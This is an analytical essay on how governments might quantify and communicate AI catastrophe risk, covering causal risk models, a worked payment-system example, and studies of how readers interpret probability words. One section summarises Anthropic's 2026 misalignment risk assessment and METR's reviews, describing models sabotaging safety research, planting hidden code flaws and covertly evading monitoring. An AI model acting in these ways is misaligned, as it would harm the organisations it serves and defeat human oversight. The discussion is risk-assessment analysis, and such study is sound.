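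The European Union has gone further than most towards asking for probabilities. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the relevant rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the result with measurable tiers set in advance. But companies that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that they can also give the estimate in "quantitative, semi-quantitative, or qualitative formats". A developer could therefore probably comply without giving any numerical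 probabilities.

Companies have mostly kept to capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers that use them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two developers, xAI and Magic, heavily emphasize numerical benchmarks, but a benchmark score measures what a model can do, not the probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions.

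At the 2026 AI summit in India, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the broadcaster NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". He had already suggested figures in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He reasoned that if a one in ten million chance per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

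The same article quotes AI company leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, without saying by when. A 10% chance of extinction is about 1% a year if it covers a decade, but about 0.1% a year if it covers a century. These rates exceed a limit of one in 100 million a year by factors of about 1 million and 100,000. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that figures like these became a public issue in September 2026. A legislator who hears such a figure should ask what event and what period it covers.

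A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low numbers. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) includes a warning that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Scoring estimates against outcomes is a weak check on this when the events are rare. If a company reports a 0.1% chance of a disaster and the real chance is 2%, its estimate will still look right 98 times out of 100. Outside assessors would have to examine how the company reached the number. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks for this kind of estimate. These are diagrams of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it, so a critic can challenge a particular link.

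Russell's interview quotes a figure of 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good objection to quoting one number for the chance of catastrophe as if no policy could alter it, but a weaker objection to numbers in general. To decide on a safeguard, a minister needs to know the chance of the harm with and without it, and the difference is the effect of the minister's choice.

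## The case for causal models with competing hypotheses

A causal model can help a minister estimate how much a safeguard would lower a risk. Most advocates of such models come from safety engineering, where people look for the part of a system most worth strengthening, or from intelligence analysis, where they more often decide which of several explanations fits the evidence.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* for combining two tasks that most work on AI risk treats separately. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation judges how likely and severe that harm is. They argue that estimates give an incomplete account of risk without scenarios, and that trading off safety against cost requires estimates as well as scenarios. So they object to giving decision-makers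 a probability without the causal steps behind it, but not to numbers themselves, which can go into a causal model at every step.

### From hazard to harm

The simplest causal model is a pathway. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts each one with a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous biological capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same capabilities are useful in medical research, so the hazard may never lead to the event. Chin then draws a flowchart of what would have to happen in between.

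In the finance minister's case, the hazard is AI that can break into well-defended networks. The event is the payment system stopping for more than a day, and the consequence is the $2 billion loss. For the hazard to cause the event, attackers must obtain the AI, choose to attack the payment system, get in, and keep it down that long. A government has a different tool for each step. It can restrict access to the AI, arrest or deter the attackers, make suppliers fix their software, or pay for a backup.

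Touzet and colleagues found that most public attempts to estimate AI risk measured only the hazard, meaning what models can do. The researchers treat a capability score as one input to a risk model, alongside the attackers' choice of target and route.

A straight line of steps suits some risks better than others. Chin, drawing on sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents, points out that small failures in a tightly connected system can interact and feed back on one another, as when a minor disruption brings down a whole supply chain. A payment stoppage might spread this way if banks that hadn't been paid stopped paying others. An assessor could draw this as a loop, but could no longer calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps.

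### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from something that has gone wrong and works forward, branching wherever events could turn out differently. Suppose intruders are inside the payment system. They have a 50% chance of disabling both the main system and its backup. If they do, there is a 50% chance that the operators need more than a day to recover. The tree has three outcomes: payments continue (50%), they stop for a day or less (25%), or they stop for longer (25%). Their probabilities must add up to 100%, so an assessor who draws the whole tree must also estimate the chance that things turn out well.

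A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward to the failures that could produce it. Engineers join these failures with "gates". An OR gate means any one failure is enough. If intruders have a 10% chance of getting in through a supplier and an independent 10% chance of getting in through a bribed employee, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%.

An AND gate means that all the failures must happen. For payments to stop, both the main system and the backup must fail. If the intruders have a 50% chance of disabling each one, and the outcomes are independent, they have a 25% chance of disabling both. But if both systems run the same software, one flaw may disable both, and the chance is 50%. Multiplying by the 50% chance of a slow recovery gives an estimate for a long stoppage of 12.5% in the first case and 25% in the second. Touzet and colleagues complain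 that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have used such trees for decades, in a method called probabilistic risk assessment. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) want to bring the method to AI but doubt that traditional fault trees will work there. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and transformers, but nobody can split a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in a way that no one has put in the tree.

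This is a strong objection to using a fault tree for the inside of an AI model. It matters less for the payment system, because people designed most of the parts that could fail and know how they connect. An assessor can treat the AI as a single component, estimate from tests what it can do, and draw the tree for everything around it. That is harder when the AI itself is the suspected attacker, because the assessor then mostly needs to explain the AI's behaviour.

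### Bayesian networks

Trees become unwieldy when one cause affects several steps. A Bayesian network, which Jackson and colleagues propose for cyber threats, handles this by giving each event a table of probabilities, with an entry for every combination of its direct causes.

Suppose the intruders' chance of getting in depends on whether a supplier has fixed a known flaw. It is 10% if the supplier has fixed it and 50% if not, and the assessor thinks there is a 75% chance that the supplier has. The overall chance of a break-in is then:

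(0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.5) = 20%

If an inspector confirms that the supplier has fixed the flaw, the chance that intruders get in falls to 10%. The assessor can also reason backward: if intruders get in, the probability that the flaw was still there rises from 25% to 62.5%, because cases with the flaw make up 12.5 of the 20 percentage points of intrusion risk. Investigators should therefore check that supplier early.

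An event with four yes-or-no causes needs a table of 16 probabilities. Where there are no records, somebody has to guess them, though an expert on suppliers can at least correct the supplier's entry.

### Two causal models with the same total

Now suppose two assessors report to the minister, and both put the chance of a day-long stoppage within two years at 0.9%. That is just below the 1% at which the $20 million safeguard becomes worth buying. Their causal models have the same four steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

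- **Model A:** 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.9%
- **Model B:** 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9%

In Model A, attackers probably have capable AI already, but they rarely choose to attack the payment system, and its defences usually hold. In Model B, attackers probably lack capable AI. If they had it, they would almost certainly attack, and they would get in twice as often as in Model A.

Then a developer publishes a capable AI model that anyone can download, and every attacker has it. The first probability becomes 1 in both causal models, and the chance of a stoppage rises to 1.5% in Model A and 9% in Model B. A minister who had seen only the two identical figures would not have known that the assessors disagreed about how much such a release would raise the risk.

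For each step, the table shows what the total would be if that step became certain and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Model A | Total if certain | Model B | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have capable AI | 60% | 1.5% | 10% | 9% |
| They attack the payment system | 30% | 3% | 90% | 1% |
| They get in | 20% | 4.5% | 40% | 2.25% |
| The stoppage lasts more than a day | 25% | 3.6% | 25% | 3.6% |

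The table shows which changes for the worse the minister should worry about. In Model B the main concern is the spread of capable AI, while in Model A it is weaker defences, followed by a recovery plan that fails. A war that made attackers more motivated would more than triple the risk in Model A but barely change it in Model B, where they are already highly motivated. The table does not show where a safeguard would do the most good today, because in both models halving the probability of any one step halves the total.

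The spread of capable AI would add $12 million to the expected loss in Model A and $162 million in Model B. If Model B is right, the minister has good reason to press for limits on publishing such AI, or for tighter security at the companies that hold it, but under Model A these measures would do little for the payment system. Once the AI has spread, the expected loss is $30 million in Model A and $180 million in Model B, so the $20 million safeguard is worth buying in both. A $60 million safeguard would be worth buying only in Model B. The best time to order the safeguard also depends on the model. If it takes a year to install, a minister who believes Model B should order it before anyone publishes the AI, even though the current risk is below the threshold.

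The decimals make these estimates look more exact than they are. If each of Model A's four probabilities could be half as large or one and a half times as large, the total could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 4.6%. The four estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all too low, so the likely range is narrower. An assessor can estimate it by drawing values at random from each probability's range thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation), but the result would probably still include the 1% threshold. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that assessors can't give precise figures for AI risks without a track record, and ask them for coarse bands instead, such as orders of magnitude.

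Some conclusions hold even if the numbers are very poor, however. How many times higher the risk becomes if the AI spreads depends only on the first step. If the probability that attackers already have the AI is above 50%, giving it to all of them would less than double the risk, however wrong the other three figures are. If the probability is 10%, the risk would rise tenfold. The minister could choose between policies on that basis without trusting either assessor's 0.9%.

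This assumes that the other steps stay the same when the AI spreads, and they may not. Defenders would also have the AI and could use it to find flaws before attackers do. The new attackers might also be less interested in payment systems than the few who had the AI before. An assessor who expects such effects can add arrows for them to a Bayesian network, and the minister can then ask what evidence supports them.

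### Testing the models against evidence

The minister now needs to know whether Model A or Model B is closer to the truth. Intelligence agencies have a procedure for this kind of problem, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Analysts first list all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who hold different views. They then list the evidence, including anything they would have expected to see but have not. They put both in a matrix and take one piece of evidence at a time, checking whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.

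Going through the matrix this way is meant to counter a common habit, which is to pick a favourite explanation and collect whatever fits it. Evidence that fits the favourite may fit its rivals equally well. Analysts therefore set aside evidence that is consistent with every hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. A small matrix for the payment system, with invented evidence, might look like this:

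| Evidence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Police find capable AI on computers seized from several criminal groups | consistent | inconsistent |
| A group that has had capable AI for two years has not attacked the payment system | consistent | inconsistent |
| Hackers keep trying to steal capable AI from its developers | inconsistent | consistent |
| In a drill, the operator takes two days to recover | consistent | consistent |

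There is one piece of evidence against Model A and two against Model B, so ACH favours Model A. Both assessors should raise their 25% estimate for a long stoppage because of the failed drill, but the drill does not help the minister choose between the two models.

Analysts next check how much the conclusion depends on a single piece of evidence. If the police had mistaken an ordinary chatbot for capable AI, each model would have one piece of evidence against it and the matrix would no longer give a reason to prefer either. Finally, analysts report how the hypotheses compare, including the ones they think less likely, and name indicators that would change their minds.

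Counting inconsistencies is crude, because evidence varies in strength. A group with capable AI has a 70% chance of leaving the payment system alone for two years in Model A, but only a 10% chance in Model B, so seeing a typical group do so is seven times as probable if Model A is right. A minister who began with even odds should then put the probability of Model A at 87.5%. A failed staged attack with capable AI would also favour Model A, but only slightly, since the chance of failure is 80% in Model A and 60% in Model B. It would raise the probability of Model A from 50% to about 57%. In an ACH matrix, an analyst would probably mark the failed attack as consistent with both models and set it aside. Experiments can test whether ACH makes analysts more accurate in practice.

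The two models can also help the minister choose indicators in advance, and the most dramatic events are not always the best indicators. If attackers used AI to get into the payment system and the operators restored it within a day, the near miss would make headlines, but it would not help distinguish the models because its probability is 2.7% in both. An AI-enabled attack that the defences repelled would get less attention but be more informative, because its probability is 14.4% in Model A and 5.4% in Model B. The most useful thing to watch is probably what groups do soon after they obtain capable AI, because the models differ most on that.

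### Why Anthropic's risk was "low"

The same issue arose in a real assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covers the AI models the company had as of 15 July. One section concerns misalignment, which here means that an AI model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic was worried that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. It described eight pathways, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws planted in computer code, and interference with decisions in major governments. It concluded that the overall risk was low.

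The section combines a causal model with probability words. Anthropic argues separately about how likely different kinds of misalignment are, how much harm they would do, and whether the company would stop that harm in time. It thinks it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent a catastrophe. Neither the American nor the British probability scale includes "somewhat likely".

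Anthropic relies on a chain of four steps for harms that it could still reverse. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where the company was monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then act in time. Anthropic calls success "likely", which means at least 55% on the British scale. If the four steps were equally probable, each would need a probability of about 86% to reach that figure. A reader who saw only the word "likely" might not realise how reliable each step has to be.

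Several of the claims also depend on the assumption that Anthropic's models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get round the company's oversight. Anthropic considers such capabilities unlikely, so it can treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there was none. If a model could hide what it was doing, the arguments that rest on observation would all fail.

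Three METR researchers reviewed the section that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

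On a probability scale, METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, but their reasons differed, and the reason determines how long the rating will hold. A risk that is low because safeguards work can stay low as models improve, provided the safeguards keep up. But if it is low because the models can't yet do much damage, it will rise as they become more capable, even if nobody makes a mistake. Similarly, the risk in Model B would be high if not for its first step, the low probability that attackers have capable AI. A minister who accepts METR's reason should treat the rating as applying only to the models of July 2026 and ask for a new rating with each more capable model. Anthropic released a more capable model, Opus 5, before METR had finished its review.

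Safeguards can also become less effective, because a more capable model may be better at evading monitoring. A company can't assume that monitoring that works on today's model will work on the next one, but it can test the monitoring and repair it. If a company relies instead on its models' limited capabilities, it can keep the risk at its current level only by not making them more capable.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, noted that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low". Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research and development, in which AI does the work of improving AI, as "low", but with less conviction, according to the post. Models already passed Anthropic's best tests of that ability, so the tests could no longer measure further progress.

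METR also doubted that rating. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) endorsed "low" for the July models but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company sets such a threshold in advance to indicate that a step towards harm has occurred while the harm itself is still unlikely. A minister told only that the risk was low would not have learned that the models may have crossed this threshold.

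### Where causal models are in use

The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories that develop the most advanced general-purpose models to do causal modelling. Chin quotes its definition of risk modelling as a structured process for "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". The Code lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The drafters avoided the more familiar term "threat modelling" because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. Chin adds that the term suggests an attacker, which some AI risks do not clearly have.

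The Code requires developers to describe risk pathways and to estimate each risk, the two tasks that Touzet and colleagues want to combine. But developers may give their estimates in words, which would make it hard for a regulator to compare companies' assessments. Requiring them to describe pathways still has some value on its own, because the regulator can ask why a company left one out.

Researchers have begun to provide methods for meeting such a duty. Chin gives example pathways to six kinds of catastrophe, including gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict, but no probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a workbook in which an assessor records the evidence and assumptions for each pathway and places its likelihood and severity in bands. The workbook then combines the results in a report card. Jackson and colleagues' networks cover only cyber threats, but they connect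 the steps numerically. Touzet and colleagues surveyed the public examples in 2025 and found that most dealt with a single field, such as hacking or biological weapons, and that few covered the whole chain from hazard to harm.

Touzet and colleagues base much of their case on older industries. They credit risk modelling with part of the improvement in the safety of nuclear power and aviation. They describe one way to apply it to AI, in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits on acceptable risk. The comparison is encouraging, but those industries also improved their equipment and learned from accidents, so it is hard to say how much the modelling contributed. All five industries that Touzet and colleagues studied also combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Developers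 can't yet give such guarantees for AI, because nobody understands well enough how AI models work inside.

Even a careful causal model can cover only the pathways that someone thought of. Anthropic claims that its eight pathways are sufficient. If they are not, the combined estimate is too low by whatever the missing ones would add, and a long, detailed list can make a reader forget to ask whether any are missing. The minister should ask each assessor how much of the total is an allowance for pathways that nobody has identified. The allowance is zero in Model A and Model B, which is certainly wrong.

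Decision-makers also need access to the evidence for the steps, and companies have reasons to withhold it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and evaluators saw a large amount of private material. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Heuer designed ACH for this kind of problem. But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. An official with only that version could read METR's main conclusions about the risk, but could not fill in most of the matrix.

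## Whether readers take the probability that was meant

An assessor who writes "unlikely" has a rough probability in mind, and the word is useful only if the minister ends up with roughly the same one. Researchers have tested this for half a century by asking people what numbers they would assign to probability words. In the 1970s, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but gave widely different percentages for most other phrases.

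The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues later ran much larger studies with sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. The IPCC has its own probability scale, on which "very likely" means more than 90%. In one study, which covered 24 countries, some readers had a link to the scale, and others saw the official range in brackets after each word. Those with the link clicked it about one time in eight. The ranges they gave for the words overlapped with the official ones by 18.5% on average, compared with 33.6% for readers who saw the brackets. Budescu and colleagues also found that interpretations varied with readers' politics and their beliefs about climate change.

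### Four ways to show the same scale

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test of the American intelligence scale in *Verbal probabilities*. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed them eight sentences from American intelligence reports. The sentences used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" twice each. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability.

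The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no guide to the words, and the second could click a link to the full scale. The third saw the official range when they moved the mouse over the word, and the fourth saw it in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

To score agreement, Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between a participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%. If a participant thought it meant 1% to 15%, the two ranges would share 10 percentage points and span 19, so the score would be 53%.

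Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this score penalises readers for being precise. The American scale defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. A reader who takes it to mean 60% to 75% has understood the scale but scores only 60%. An analyst who writes "likely" means the probability is somewhere in the official range, and may well have a narrower range in mind. Mandel and Irwin therefore reanalysed the data by measuring how much of each reader's range fell inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%.

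A low score on the first measure could mean that readers misunderstood the word or that they understood it and gave a narrow range. Defenders of the official scale could have used this ambiguity to dismiss the results. A simpler measure is whether the reader's best estimate falls inside the official range, although by this measure 54% and 10% are equally wrong readings of "likely". The table gives average results on all three measures.

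| What readers saw | Overlap as a share of both ranges (Wintle and colleagues) | Share of the reader's range inside the official one (Mandel and Irwin) | Best estimates inside the official range (Wintle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Word, with a link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Word, with a pop-up range | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Word, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

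How badly the words perform depends on the measure, but brackets perform best by a wide margin on all three. The link is closest to what intelligence agencies do now, since they print the scale separately from the sentence. On Mandel and Irwin's measure, the link improved agreement by 9 percentage points, compared with 31 for the brackets.

The best estimates probably matter most to a minister who has to compare a probability with a threshold. About six in ten fell inside the official range even without a guide, so people don't read these words at random. But the rest missed, even though the official ranges for these four words are 15 to 25 percentage points wide.

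One problem with the link was that only 47% of the people who had it ever used it, and they used it for an average of two of the eight sentences. Even these people reached an overlap of only 44% on the original measure. "Unlikely" had the lowest agreement of the four words, which is a problem for assessors of AI risk because they often need it.

### Words, numbers or both

Mandel and Irwin also tested whether readers who have the number need the word. They showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a five-step NATO scale on which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. Participants then read about an imaginary humanitarian crisis and an analyst's forecast of how likely it was that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, die. Some saw the probability only as the word "likely" or "unlikely", some as the word with its range, and others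 only as the range.

People who saw only a word gave a median best estimate of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had read the scale moments earlier. People who saw a range did much better, and they did equally well with or without a word beside it.

Many of the word-only readers answered exactly 50%, which people sometimes do when they mean "I don't know". About 11% of the word-only group gave 50% with no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't translate probability words into numbers at all. The forecast was about *half* of the civilians, which may also have encouraged the answer. When the researchers removed the 50% answers, the medians for both words moved into the official ranges, but readers who had seen numbers still agreed with the scale better than those who had seen only words.

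These results favour putting a range in the sentence. However, Mandel and Irwin point out that in "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word "likely". A reader could easily take it as the analyst's estimate for this particular event, when the analyst might think the chance is 75% to 85%. Giving only the analyst's own range as numbers would avoid the confusion.

Another solution is to keep the word and put the analyst's own estimate in brackets after it. A Canadian intelligence unit did something close to this between 2004 and 2011, writing phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that its staff resisted at first, because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but then got used to them.

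For a catastrophic AI risk, the minister would learn far more from "remote chance (0.1–1%)" than from "remote chance (up to 5%)". The word may also distort how people read the number. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) found that people reading about the side effects of a cancer treatment overestimated the risks more when a word such as "common" came with "up to 1 in 10" than when the number stood alone.

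### Confidence mistaken for probability

*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, the first of which included 41 intelligence analysts. Most of the non-analysts preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about evenly split. Yet most people in both groups considered numbers more informative, so analysts who prefer words do not necessarily believe that words are more informative.

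The participants also estimated what probabilities an assessor meant by a probability word combined with a confidence level. In principle, the confidence level should mainly change the width of the estimated range. If an assessor puts the chance of a payment stoppage at 10%, high confidence might mean a range of 8% to 12%, and low confidence a range of 2% to 30%. But both analysts and non-analysts confused confidence with probability. The confidence level affected where they placed the range more than how wide they made it.

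Confusing confidence with probability matters a great deal for unlikely disasters. Suppose an assessor tells a minister that an AI-enabled attack is very unlikely to kill thousands of people, and adds that confidence in this judgement is low. If the assessor's best estimate is 5%, the true chance can be at most 5 points lower but could be much higher, so low confidence is a reason to worry more. A minister who thinks "low" describes the probability could easily be further reassured.

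Confidence levels are hard to interpret even for a reader who keeps them separate from probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, distinguish three things an analyst might mean by confidence, which are how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much new information could change it. The three can differ within one assessment. The records of past payment outages might be excellent while experts disagree about what they imply for attacks that use AI, and a staged attack next month might resolve the disagreement. The minister could not learn any of this from "moderate confidence". The assessor could instead write that the estimate is 10%, that reasonable estimates range from 2% to 30%, and that a staged attack would narrow that range most.

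Irwin and Mandel found that one person's interpretations of a probability word can also be inconsistent. They asked analysts and non-analysts for their best estimate of what probability "likely" and "unlikely" each meant and, after some other tasks, for the lowest and highest probabilities each word could mean. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-analysts gave inconsistent answers.

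### A scale based on how people use the words

If people keep using their own meanings for probability phrases, an agency could build its scale from those meanings. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) built such a scale from the ratings of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts rated how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. The average ratings for each phrase form a curve that peaks at the best-fitting number. The researchers set the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed.

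They then tested the new scale on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the analysts' judgements fell within its ranges, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the one Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time. For most phrases, the analysts' own usage was closer to the American scale than to the British one. In a similar exercise with readers of climate reports, a scale built from usage raised agreement from about 25% to between 40% and 50%.

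The samples of analysts were small, and the method has a serious drawback for rare events. On average, the Canadian analysts thought 23% was the best number for "remote chance", slightly higher than their figure for "very unlikely". On the climate scale that Ho and colleagues derived from usage, "very unlikely" covers 0% to 15%. More readers will understand a word correctly if its range is that wide, but they will learn less from it.

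More recent studies have found similar problems with the current British terms. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a diagram of people who might belong to an insurgent group. The diagram labelled each person's link to the group with a probability phrase, and participants estimated the chance that the person was a member.

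| Phrase | British range | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | 30% |
| highly unlikely | about 10–20% | 10% |
| unlikely | about 25–35% | 30% |
| realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | 60% |
| likely | about 55–75% | 70% |
| highly likely | about 80–90% | 85% |
| almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | 95% |

Most of the medians are in or very near the official ranges. The exceptions are "remote chance", which individuals put anywhere from 5% to 65%, and "realistic possibility". The participants were not native English speakers, so British readers might do better. But many AI assessments, including the scientific reports written for many governments, also go to non-native speakers. The researchers also tried showing the probability by making the links darker or thicker, but neither was clearly better than words.

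English speakers also disagree about what "realistic possibility" means. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports on an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people disagreed more about this phrase than about any other. A reader who gave the phrase the Dutch median probability would take the NCSC's "realistic possibility" of more vulnerable critical systems by 2027 to mean more likely than not, but the British scale puts it just below even odds.

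*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a review of 20 studies, covering 52 expressions, in which the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz did find that different populations broadly agreed on most of the expressions. The main exception was "possible", the word that Kent had set aside for events whose odds nobody could estimate. But individuals can differ a lot even when averages agree. In a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, the average reading of "likely" was a sensible 59%, but the answers for the study's three probability words covered almost the whole scale. An assessor writing for one minister therefore cannot assume that the minister will read a probability word as the average reader does.

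### Words that imply a recommendation

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but make the reader think about different things. For example, a report could describe a 10% chance that AI systems will escape human control by 2035 by saying "there is a chance" or "it is doubtful" that they will. The first phrase draws attention to how this might happen, and the second to why it might not. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

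Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when this was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability, so people seem to have taken the phrases as advice. In the second experiment in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly.

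An intelligence analyst who must not recommend policy could therefore do so by accident. Saying "there is a chance" of losing control of AI suggests that the government should prepare, while saying "it is doubtful" suggests that it can wait. Saying "10%" leaves the minister freer to decide whether that is a lot, and makes it harder for the analyst to slip in an opinion, deliberately or not.

An official scale limits the analyst's choice of phrase, but the lowest step on the British scale, "remote chance", draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, while the next, "highly unlikely", draws attention to the possibility that it won't. If an assessor raised the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from 4% to 12%, the wording would change from "a remote chance" to "highly unlikely", and the minister might think the risk had fallen. The Dutch medians suggest that this is a real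 danger, since participants put "remote chance" at 30% and "highly unlikely" at 10%.

### Severe and unfamiliar harms

Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people also read a higher probability into the same expression when the outcome was more severe. An assessor might use "unlikely" to mean 30% for both a brief payment delay and an AI-enabled attack that killed thousands, but readers would tend to think the attack more probable. If they then calculated an expected loss, they would count the severity twice, once in the size of the loss and again in the inflated probability.

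People also take the same words to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones, according to research cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how AI models express uncertainty. A "good chance" of rain in London probably sounds higher than a "good chance" of an earthquake there. This effect should lower the probability that people read into a warning about an AI catastrophe, because nothing like it has happened before.

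A catastrophe caused by AI would be both severe and unprecedented, so the two effects work in opposite directions. Nobody seems to have measured which is stronger for AI risk, and the answer could easily differ between readers. A minister who has just read about deaths in an AI-enabled attack may think mostly about the severity, while a colleague who has heard many failed predictions of disaster may think about how rarely such disasters happen. They could then take "unlikely" in the same assessment to mean different probabilities.

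Words for very small risks can also lead readers to overestimate those risks, a problem researchers have studied most closely in medicine. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of medicine leaflets, describes a study of 120 patients who took cholesterol-lowering statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18% on average, while those given the number instead put it at 2.1%. European rules define a "rare" side effect as one that affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, so even the patients given numbers greatly overestimated the risk.

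An assessor who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance therefore can't expect "remote chance" to convey this, and should not rely on a bare "0.1%" either. A comparison might help, for example with the chance of another disaster the government already plans for. The assessor would have to choose the comparison carefully, because it could also imply a recommendation.

### The defence of the printed scale

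Agencies can reply that they already print the scale in their reports or publish it, so readers can look up what "unlikely" means. Their strongest argument is that most of these experiments tested people who saw the scale once, in an online survey, whereas a minister who reads intelligence assessments every week has years to learn what the words mean. Some results suggest that such learning is possible. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment with the NATO scale, people who chose to look at it again before answering understood the words better. Mandel had also found earlier that readers' interpretations matched a Canadian intelligence unit's intended meanings quite well.

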